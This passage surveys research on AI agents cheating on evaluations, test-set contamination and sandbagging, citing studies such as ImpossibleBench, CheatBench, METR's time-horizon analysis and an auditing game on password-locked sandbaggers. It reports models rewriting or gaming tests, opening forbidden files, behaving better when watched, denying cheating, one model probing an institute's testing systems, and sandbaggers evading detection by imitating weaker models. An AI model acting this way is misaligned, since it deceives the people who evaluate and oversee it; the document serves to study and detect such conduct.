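Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoid the need for a null model of ability by setting tasks on which ability doesn't help. They take ordinary programming tasks and change the unit tests so that they contradict the instructions. Suppose the instructions ask for a function that reports whether a number is prime, and an altered test requires it to report that 7 is not. A correct function will fail. To pass, an agent has to make its function wrong about 7 or interfere with the test. (An honest bug could have the same effect, but only if it produced exactly the wrong answer that the test required and left all the other answers right.)

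Each task comes in two versions. The "one-off" version changes a single expected answer, as in the example. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different answer, so no consistent function can satisfy both. There are 103 tasks of each kind from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming puzzles, and 349 of each kind from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in published software. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the alterations. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers ran the altered tests on the software with the known correct repair and on the unrepaired software, and removed any task where either one passed.

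An honest agent will practically never pass such a task, so a single pass is decisive.

Zhong and colleagues tested eight models. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. More capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

These rates depend heavily on the instructions. The loosest prompt told the agent to follow the specification, pass all the tests and not modify them. With that prompt, GPT-5 and o3 passed more than 85% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. Calling this cheating seems harsh, because the agent was told to do two incompatible things. The strictest prompt told the agent to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, and not to tailor its code to the tests. This prompt reduced the rate to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. The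 SWE-bench figures above are better evidence of cheating because they come from a similarly strict prompt.

Some agents also cheated much less when they had an easy way to give up. When Zhong and colleagues let them end a task by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

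The percentages are less exact than they look, because some of the altered tests don't work. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) leaves out 54 of 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones because their altered test files were broken. An agent that repairs such a file may only be fixing an obvious fault, but its pass counts as cheating. An agent that leaves the file alone fails even if it was willing to cheat, which lowers the measured cheating rate.

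### Newer models and planted shortcuts

In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran the LiveCodeBench tasks on three newer models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), compared with 2.8% for the stronger Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for the smaller Haiku 5.5. All of these passes were on one-off tasks, where Sonnet's rate was 43%. Ghosh then added one sentence to Sonnet's instructions and repeated 60 of the one-off tasks.

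| Sentence added | Impossible tasks passed, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| "This session is recorded." | 6 |
| Do not write code that treats the test inputs as special cases | 1 |

Sonnet did no worse on the ordinary versions of the tasks. An evaluator therefore can't measure a cheating rate once and apply it elsewhere, as is more or less possible with a chess rating.

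An agent's cheating rate may also fall only while the agent believes that someone is checking. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which its author calls very tentative, in which models were told that their task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. If a model behaves better when it knows it is being tested, its test results will understate how often it cheats in ordinary work.

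Another objection to impossible tasks is that an agent may conclude the task is broken and try to repair it. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses tasks that look possible and includes a shortcut in each. For example, an agent has to work out from visual clues where a photograph was taken, and a file elsewhere on the computer contains the coordinates. The agent is counted as cheating if it tries to read the file, but not if it only notices it. Across ten kinds of task, the cheating rates of nine current agents ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7.

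This design identifies cheating with somewhat less certainty than ImpossibleBench does. Many of the prompts don't explicitly forbid the shortcut, so whether an agent cheated depends on whether it should have understood from the context that the shortcut was off limits. But the results show that a clean record in one activity is a poor predictor of behaviour in another. GPT-6 Sol never looked for the existing repair in software tasks, yet it cheated in every writing task.

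These designs also don't show how often an agent cheats on ordinary tests. Suppose an agent can honestly solve 80% of the tasks in a test and cheats successfully on half of the rest. It will pass 90% of the tasks, and only one in nine of those passes will involve cheating. An evaluator has to look at what the agent did to find them.

### What transcripts add

A transcript is the log of an agent's actions and visible reasoning during a task. Kouremetis and colleagues' study had 1,518 transcripts, with an average of about 111 messages each. Evaluators therefore use other language models to do most of the reading. CAISI found that these reviewer models worked better when they were given the intended solution and examples of what did and didn't count as cheating. It combined the verdicts of several reviewer models, and people checked each reported case of successful cheating.

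CAISI found few successful attempts to cheat. GPT-5 used an online solution in three Cybench runs and o3 in one. Among 498 SWE-bench tasks, o3 copied from a later version of the software in two, and in five o4-mini wrote code that passed the tests without properly fixing the fault. Failed attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none succeeded.

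Other audits of Cybench found very different rates of cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues put CAISI's figure at about 0.3% of logs. They also cite Meerkat, an audit of several public benchmarks, which found cheating in 3.4% of successful Cybench runs. Their own study found cheating in 37.1% of passes, but they counted more kinds of behaviour and tested newer models with web search tools. They did not forbid the models from using those tools to find solutions, so many of these passes broke no stated rule.

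The same study gives a better estimate of deliberate rule-breaking. A standard warning against cheating reduced the share of tasks in which the agent tried to cheat from 33.0% to 18.6%. A severe warning, which listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, reduced it to 8.5%. Under the severe warning, 11 of 185 passes, or about 6%, still involved cheating.

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited 3,810 passing runs for Scale AI. They counted a violation only if the transcript showed how the agent cheated, that it did so knowingly, and that the cheating was relevant to the grade. The table shows the share of passed tasks with a violation on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench.

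| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

Most of the recent fall in violations came from agents making less use of one shortcut, retrieving the official repair from the software's stored history. The newest models may be more honest, but Luo and colleagues did not keep test conditions the same, so the history or the internet may have been unavailable in some runs. Selection explains only a little of the fall. If a model stops cheating on a task it can't solve without cheating, it fails the task, which is then no longer counted. But on the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, Fable 5 still had violations in 67%.

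CheatBench reports similar rates of cheating on software tasks, 10% for Fable 5.1 and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. But across all ten kinds of task, Fable 5.1 cheated 46% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 47%. Their improvement on software evidently doesn't extend to every other kind of task.

All of these audits depend on the reviewers' accuracy. ImpossibleBench helps test that accuracy because it supplies transcripts known to involve cheating. Zhong and colleagues found that model reviewers caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on the LiveCodeBench tasks, but only 42% to 65% on the more complicated SWE-bench tasks. In some cases they missed, the agent had given a plausible excuse, such as keeping the software compatible with older versions. When researchers gave agents internet access in *ProgramBench* (2026), a test of rebuilding whole programs, nine model reviewers disagreed on 40% to 57% of the stronger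 models' tasks.

A clean verdict on a long task is therefore fairly weak evidence that the agent didn't cheat. If 30 of every 100 passes involve cheating, and reviewers catch half of those and wrongly flag none of the others, they clear 85 passes. Of those, 15, or about 18%, involve cheating.

### Asking the agent

An evaluator might try to avoid this effort by asking the agent whether it cheated, or by looking for an admission in its written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute examined both methods on security tasks like Cybench's in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026. Every model the institute tested sometimes attempted to cheat, and more capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others. The institute treats its measured cheating rates as lower bounds because the language model used to check the transcripts may have missed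 some attempts.

The models did not reliably report what they had done when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but said it was allowed, and they may have misunderstood the rules. A denial is therefore weak evidence that an agent didn't cheat, and even a truthful agent may fail to report cheating if it interprets the rules differently from the evaluator.

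Written reasoning was not much better. Models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the action in question. When the reasoning did discuss whether an action was cheating, the model sometimes went ahead anyway. In an example from Phan and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 was designing a protein in what it had been told was an assessment of its abilities. It wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's submission, then opened the file in its next action.

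In one case the institute's task was impossible because someone had misconfigured it. The model tried to get into the institute's testing systems by running code on an outside service. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

The institute says that people review the transcripts behind its published results and that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated without being caught. But it tested its automated reviewer only on cheating that people had already found, so the test gives little evidence of whether the reviewer can catch kinds of cheating that everyone has missed.

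### Eleven hours or 270?

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that cheating could decide the overall result of an evaluation. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, with length counted as the time a skilled person would need. In June 2026 it tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

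| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

The estimates can differ so much because they depend on how the evaluator counts cheated runs. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if the cheated runs count as failures, 80% if they count as successes, and 60% if the evaluator leaves them out. A 30% rate would put the model's time horizon below 20 hours, and the other two rates would put it above.

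METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives the 11.3 hours. That is a sensible penalty, but it assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly. Kouremetis and colleagues' results show that this assumption can be very wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 passed only eight puzzles without cheating when given no warning, but 20 when given the standard warning. Without the warning, it had evidently cheated on many puzzles that it could have solved honestly.

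Counting the cheated runs as successes is the opposite mistake, because it credits the model with answers it may have copied. The result is also far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable, because a test of tasks that take up to a day provides little evidence about tasks that take weeks.

Excluding the runs in which it detected cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. The remaining runs may also be a biased sample. If the model tends to cheat after honest attempts have failed, excluding those runs removes many of its failures and makes it look more capable. Any cheating that METR didn't detect counts as honest success in all three estimates.

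METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. That judgement is reasonable, but it depends on the new model resembling its predecessors, which the test was supposed to check. METR also warned that if later models misbehave much less, they may have learned to avoid detection.

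### When one agent's cheating spreads

The usual margins of error for these rates assume that runs are independent. Evaluators generally test agents one at a time, but developers increasingly deploy them in teams that share files and messages. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied such teams using ImpossibleBench tasks in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

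When agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams, each agent could read a file of its teammates' earlier submissions, which showed whether an automatic check had accepted them. When the file contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

In the first round, 33% of the team agents cheated before any teammate had submitted anything they could imitate. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When he gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated.

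Agents also copied cheats that had been rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. A rejected submission still shows the next agent how to pass the test. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2% of the time. This gap alone would not prove copying, because agents cheat more on some problems than on others. On one problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. The experiments with planted submissions are stronger evidence of copying, because Vaid controlled what each agent saw.

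As a rough calculation, suppose each agent in a team of 16 has a 7% chance of cheating in the first round. If they act independently, on average about one of them will cheat, and there is a 69% chance that at least one will. If that cheat is accepted and everyone sees it, 94% of the team will probably cheat in the next round. In the 31% of teams where no one cheats in the first round, only about 4% of agents will cheat in the second. The average rate in the second round is then 66%, more than nine times the 7% you would expect from testing agents one at a time.

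The agents in such a team also provide much less evidence than their number implies. If the correlation between teammates is ρ and each team has n members, the variance of the measured rate is larger than it would be for independent agents by a factor of

1 + (n − 1)ρ.

In this example ρ is about 0.77, so the factor is 12.6. A test of 1,600 agents in 100 teams would therefore measure the cheating rate about as precisely as a test of 127 independent agents. An evaluator who multiplied the teammates' likelihood ratios together would repeat the mistake in the Sally Clark case, where the prosecution used a figure calculated as if two deaths in one family were unrelated.

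Even one agent's results on successive tasks may not be independent. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Evaluators can therefore make results mostly independent by starting each run afresh and keeping agents from seeing one another's work. But such tests show only how agents behave alone, and many will work in teams. Vaid recommends also running tests in which agents see one another's graded work. In those tests, evaluators should count each team, rather than each agent, as one observation.

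## Can scores show that an AI system had seen the answers or is hiding its ability?

A model can know a test's answers in advance if someone posted them online and they ended up in its training data. Its transcript then shows no sign of cheating, because it never had to look anything up. This contamination raises the model's score above its real ability, while sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, lowers it. In both cases the investigator has to estimate what the model would otherwise have scored.

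### The published order of the questions

Companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders have to look in a model's behaviour for signs of contamination, meaning that it was trained on the test questions. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a test based on the order of the questions. A language model assigns a probability to any text, including a whole file of test questions. If the questions are independent of each other, there is no reason for a model to assign the published order a higher probability than any other order unless it has memorised parts of the file.

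The simplest version of the test compares the published order with m random shuffles. If k of the shuffles are more probable than the published order, then

p = (k + 1) / (m + 1).

If none of 99 shuffles is more probable than the published order, p is 0.01. A p-value of one in a billion would take a billion shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also devised a version that needs less computation. They split the file into 50 blocks, measured how much more probable the published order was than the average shuffle in each block, and tested whether the average difference was above zero.

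To measure the test's power, the researchers trained a small model on Wikipedia text with ten test sets mixed in. The block version detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times, with p-values below one in ten billion, but missed all three that appeared once. The researchers also tested four public models on eight benchmarks and found little contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions. If none of the models were contaminated, about 30 tests would produce at least one p-value that low about 3% of the time.

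*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the same test to multilingual benchmarks and flagged several models of similar size. One of the flagged benchmarks, XQuAD, groups several questions under each passage, so even a model that had never seen it might assign a higher probability to the published order. But that would not easily explain why the basic version of Gemma passed.

The order test needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. It also detects only copies that keep roughly the original order, and it doesn't measure how much those copies raised the score.

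### New problems of the same difficulty

A more direct method is to write new questions and see whether the score falls. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8k, a popular set of school maths problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models.

The comparison is fair only if the new problems are no harder. When Zhang and colleagues showed people four old problems and one new one, the participants picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two language models trained only on data from before 2021, the year GSM8k came out, also did about equally well on both sets.

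Some newer models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k's new problems than on GSM8k. If a model scores 80% on GSM8k's 1,319 test questions and 72% on GSM1k, the standard error of the difference is about 1.7 points, which gives a z-score of 4.7. A 2-point gap could easily occur by chance. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8k's text also tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that memorization partly caused them.

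The leading models of the time showed almost no drop. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these models had learned to solve such problems whether or not they had seen the answers. But the test can't detect much contamination in very strong models, because a model that would score 95% without having seen the answers can gain at most five points from memorizing them.

### A score of 72% where 37% was expected

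Matching the difficulty of two tests takes a lot of work. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) instead uses other models to correct for differences in difficulty. It runs a group of reference models on both the suspect benchmark and a comparable one, then fits a curve that predicts a model's score on the suspect benchmark from its score on the comparable one. In the paper's example, a model scores 60% on the comparable benchmark. The curve predicts 37% on the suspect benchmark, but the model scores 72%, an excess of 35 points. *ConStat* repeats the calculation with resampled questions and reference models to find out how large an excess chance could produce.

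Dekoninck and colleagues tested this method on 61 models that they had deliberately contaminated. It detected 98% of them when the comparable benchmark consisted of new questions of the same kind. When the benchmark consisted of the old questions reworded, it detected 89% of the models trained on the original wording.

Among public models, the basic version of Mistral-7B scored about 8 points more on GSM8k than expected. The order test had found no significant evidence of contamination for Mistral-7B on the same benchmark, with a p-value of 0.51. The two results are compatible, because a model can benefit from scattered or reworded copies of the test questions without remembering their order in the file.

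A large excess can also have a cause other than contamination. Microsoft's Phi-2 scored 39 points higher on GSM8k than predicted from its score on MathQA, another maths benchmark. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect the formats explain this, since GSM8k lets a model write out its working and MathQA requires an immediate choice. The method also measures contamination only relative to the reference models, so it would miss a benchmark that had leaked to all of them equally.

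### Forecasting events that have already happened

Contamination is an especially awkward problem in tests of AI forecasters. Researchers often ask a model to forecast past events as if they hadn't happened yet, because they can then mark the answers immediately. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the outcome can leak into these tests.

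A model can sometimes deduce the answer to a question from the fact that the researchers already know it. Suppose somebody had asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A model that gets this question in 2025 can deduce that the answer is no if it realises that the researchers already have the answer, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier test and 10% in another allowed deductions of this kind.

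If the model can search the web, researchers usually restrict it to pages from before the event. But websites update old pages without changing the date. Paleka and colleagues searched for pages published before October 2024 about Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese group, and found one that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize the group won that October. Even correctly dated results can hint at the answer, because today's search engine ranks them using later information about what was important.

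*ForecastGym* (2026) measures how well date filters keep out search results published after a cutoff. The search provider Exa gave no date for 61% of its results, and its filter let all of those through. Another provider, Serper, still returned 12% of results dated after the cutoff. The Brier score, the usual measure of a forecast's error, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. With Exa's filtered results, Google's Gemini scored 0.080, far better than any model or the market did with evidence collected before the outcome was known.

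*Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 216 Polymarket questions, replacing web search with a frozen archive of about 18 million Reddit posts and comments. Models could read only those written before a set date. Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of nine models, and the largest relative improvement was from 0.234 to 0.179. But the archive made forecasts worse on questions such as whether a song would reach number one, because models mistook fans' excitement for evidence.

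The archive excludes later pages, but the choice of questions still depended on the outcomes. Ye and colleagues kept only questions for which the archive contained strong evidence for the side that turned out to be right. A real forecaster can't know in advance which questions those are, so the experiment probably exaggerates how much search helps.

### Memory or up-to-date knowledge?

The model may also have memorized the outcome during training. Evaluators usually check for this by comparing its forecasts of events before and after its cutoff, the date when its training data end. If the forecasts are much more accurate for the earlier events, evaluators suspect that the model memorized those outcomes.

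Zhang and Stadie show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) that this check can wrongly flag models that had not seen the answers. They tested five leading models only on questions that were settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none could have seen the outcomes. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of their questions. A model's knowledge becomes outdated after its cutoff, so it forecasts events soon after that date better than later ones.

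Zhang and Stadie also prove that scores alone can't distinguish memory from honest knowledge. A model with an average Brier score of 0.10 on events before its cutoff may be a good forecaster, or it may be one that would have scored 0.20 without its memory. Asking it more questions of the same kind would not show which it is.

But an investigator can look for a sudden change at the cutoff, because a model's memory of outcomes stops there, while honest knowledge should fade gradually. Zhang and Stadie measure a model's advantage over other models just before its cutoff and subtract its advantage just after. To test the method, they applied it to LiveCodeBench, whose programming puzzles have known dates and were already known to have leaked. GPT-4o's advantage fell by 9.0 percentage points at its cutoff and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 9.5. Neither model's advantage changed significantly at any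 other date tested.

On forecasting questions, DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 showed no significant jump when compared with models from other companies. But when compared with forecasts that earlier OpenAI models had made in real time, GPT-5.5 showed a jump of 0.078 in Brier score at its December 2025 cutoff, with a 95% interval of 0.057 to 0.124. Only 60 of the 399 questions came from before the cutoff. The result suggests that GPT-5.5 remembered some outcomes, perhaps just from news in its training data, and doesn't suggest that anyone cheated. The other models may also have remembered outcomes, since the comparisons between companies could easily miss jumps smaller than 0.05 to 0.11.

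Even a vague memory can distort a score a lot. Suppose a model would honestly give an event a 40% chance, and the event happens. Its Brier score is 0.6², or 0.36. If a faint memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls to 0.3², or 0.09. Half of the leaked information has removed three-quarters of the error. In general, if memory moves the forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome, it removes

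1 − (1 − w)²

of the error. The gain is therefore largest on surprising events, where an honest forecast would have been badly wrong.

Zhang and Stadie tested this by training two copies of a model on the same news-style documents, but with the outcomes removed from one copy's documents. The Brier score of the copy that saw the outcomes improved by about 0.01 with one document on a question and by 0.063 with 64. With 64 documents, it improved by 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and by 0.128 on the hardest fifth.

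Short records may not contain enough events for any of these methods. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) considers models that forecast inflation from old statements by the US Federal Reserve. In one of its probes, the model gets only a date, with no statement to interpret, and has to state what happened afterwards. But a single year contains too few quarters with differing outcomes to tell whether the model remembers each quarter's outcome.

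### Questions that nobody can answer yet

The cleanest record comes from questions whose answers do not exist when the model makes its forecast. If it gives a probability on Monday for something that happens on Friday, no training document or web page can have contained the outcome, and the person who chose the question didn't know it either. Researchers then don't have to trust a published cutoff or a date filter. But they may have to wait months for the results, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

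A clean record can still mislead. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model could guess who will win an election and base all its other political forecasts on that guess. If the election is a toss-up, the model has an even chance of an excellent record, but most of that record would come from one lucky guess. A model can also copy the market price, so matching the market is little evidence of skill. In *ForecastGym*'s live tests, the models did worse than the market, even when the researchers averaged the models' forecasts.

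### Thirty-five right out of a hundred

Psychologists developed a test to detect people who fake memory loss, for example to win compensation. They show someone 100 pictures, then present each one beside a new picture and ask which is familiar. A person who remembers nothing should get about 50 right by guessing. The probability of guessing 35 or fewer correctly is about 0.002, so a score of 35 suggests the person recognised many of the pictures and deliberately chose the wrong ones.

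The test catches only people who fake too many wrong answers. Someone who recognises every picture but answers at random will score about 50, like someone with no memory of them. Someone who gives the wrong answer 60% of the time will score 35 or less only about 18% of the time. An agent that could score 90 but deliberately scores 75 is far above the threshold and looks like an honest agent of lower ability. Cacioli (2026) notes in *Below-Chance Blindness* that scores below chance are rare even among people who are faking.

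Cacioli tried the method on three small language models. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects, and the questions had ten options, so guessing would give 10%. When he told the models to underperform deliberately, the lowest score in any subject was 15.6%, so none fell below chance. Two of the models, Qwen and Phi, mostly ignored the instruction, though they were able to avoid correct answers. When he told them to choose the *least* likely answer, both scored far below chance in most subjects, and Qwen scored 2.4% in economics.

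The third model, Llama-3-8B, did get worse, but mainly by favouring certain letters. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) reordered the answer options and found that the model still chose E about half the time. It got 72% of questions right when E was correct and 4% when A was correct. An evaluator could easily spot such a pattern. But nobody has measured how often honest models under pressure produce it, and a more capable model would not need such a crude method.

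### Hard questions right and easy ones wrong

A sandbagging model may give itself away by failing questions that it should find easy. Test designers use item response theory to say which questions those are. In its common form, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Take a model with an ability of 1 and two questions of difficulty −2 and 2, both with a = 1. It has a 95% chance of getting the easy one right and a 27% chance with the hard one. If it gets one of the two right, it is about 55 times more likely to be the easy one. One reversal means little, but many in the same record are hard to explain by low ability.

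Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested this idea on a set of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, then looked for improbable patterns of refusals. With the threshold set to flag 10% of ordinary models, the test caught 90% of models that were extra cautious only in their weakest category, 97% of those that changed their behavior only when they saw a trigger phrase, and 35% of those that were extra cautious on every request. The last group was harder to catch because their answers looked like those of a model that was simply more cautious.

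To catch these, the researchers also compared each model's estimated level with its past level. The two tests together caught 94% to 97% of every kind. But a newly released model has no past level to compare. And with a 10% false positive rate, about nine in ten flags would be wrong if one model in 100 were sandbagging. The sandbagging models in the experiment were also pretending to be safer than usual, which raised their scores, so the experiment doesn't show that the tests would catch a model hiding a skill.

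### A blind audit of five models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a much harder test, run by the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners. One team prepared five models. Two did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a secret password. The other three were honest, but the team gave them odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to mislead the auditors. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which models were hiding their ability. It could try different prompts, read the models' answers and examine their internal activity.

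The auditors judged only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbaggers and accused all three honest models. After another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models, they found the sandbagger they had missed but still judged three of the five wrongly. Five models are too few to establish a general error rate, particularly since the first team was trying to cause mistakes. Three false accusations out of three are compatible with a true false-accusation rate of about 40%.

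The sandbaggers were hardest to detect when the first team had trained them to imitate a real, weaker model. If a strong model answers exactly as a weaker one would, no test of the answers can tell the two apart. The answers are equally probable from either model, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

Asking a model whether it is sandbagging, or hiding its ability, doesn't settle the question, because some models falsely confess. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports how ordinary models answered 11 yes-or-no questions about whether they sandbag. Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed on three questions and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on six, though three models from other developers made no false confessions.

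Training the models further worked best in the audit. A single correct answer to a test question was enough to restore every sandbagger's full performance. The training also improved some honest models, perhaps by showing them what kind of answer the test required, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. An evaluator who mainly needs to know what a model can do could still use the higher score. Taylor and colleagues recommend such training as a precaution for now, but warn that it may work less well on a model that underperforms for its own reasons than on one locked with a password.
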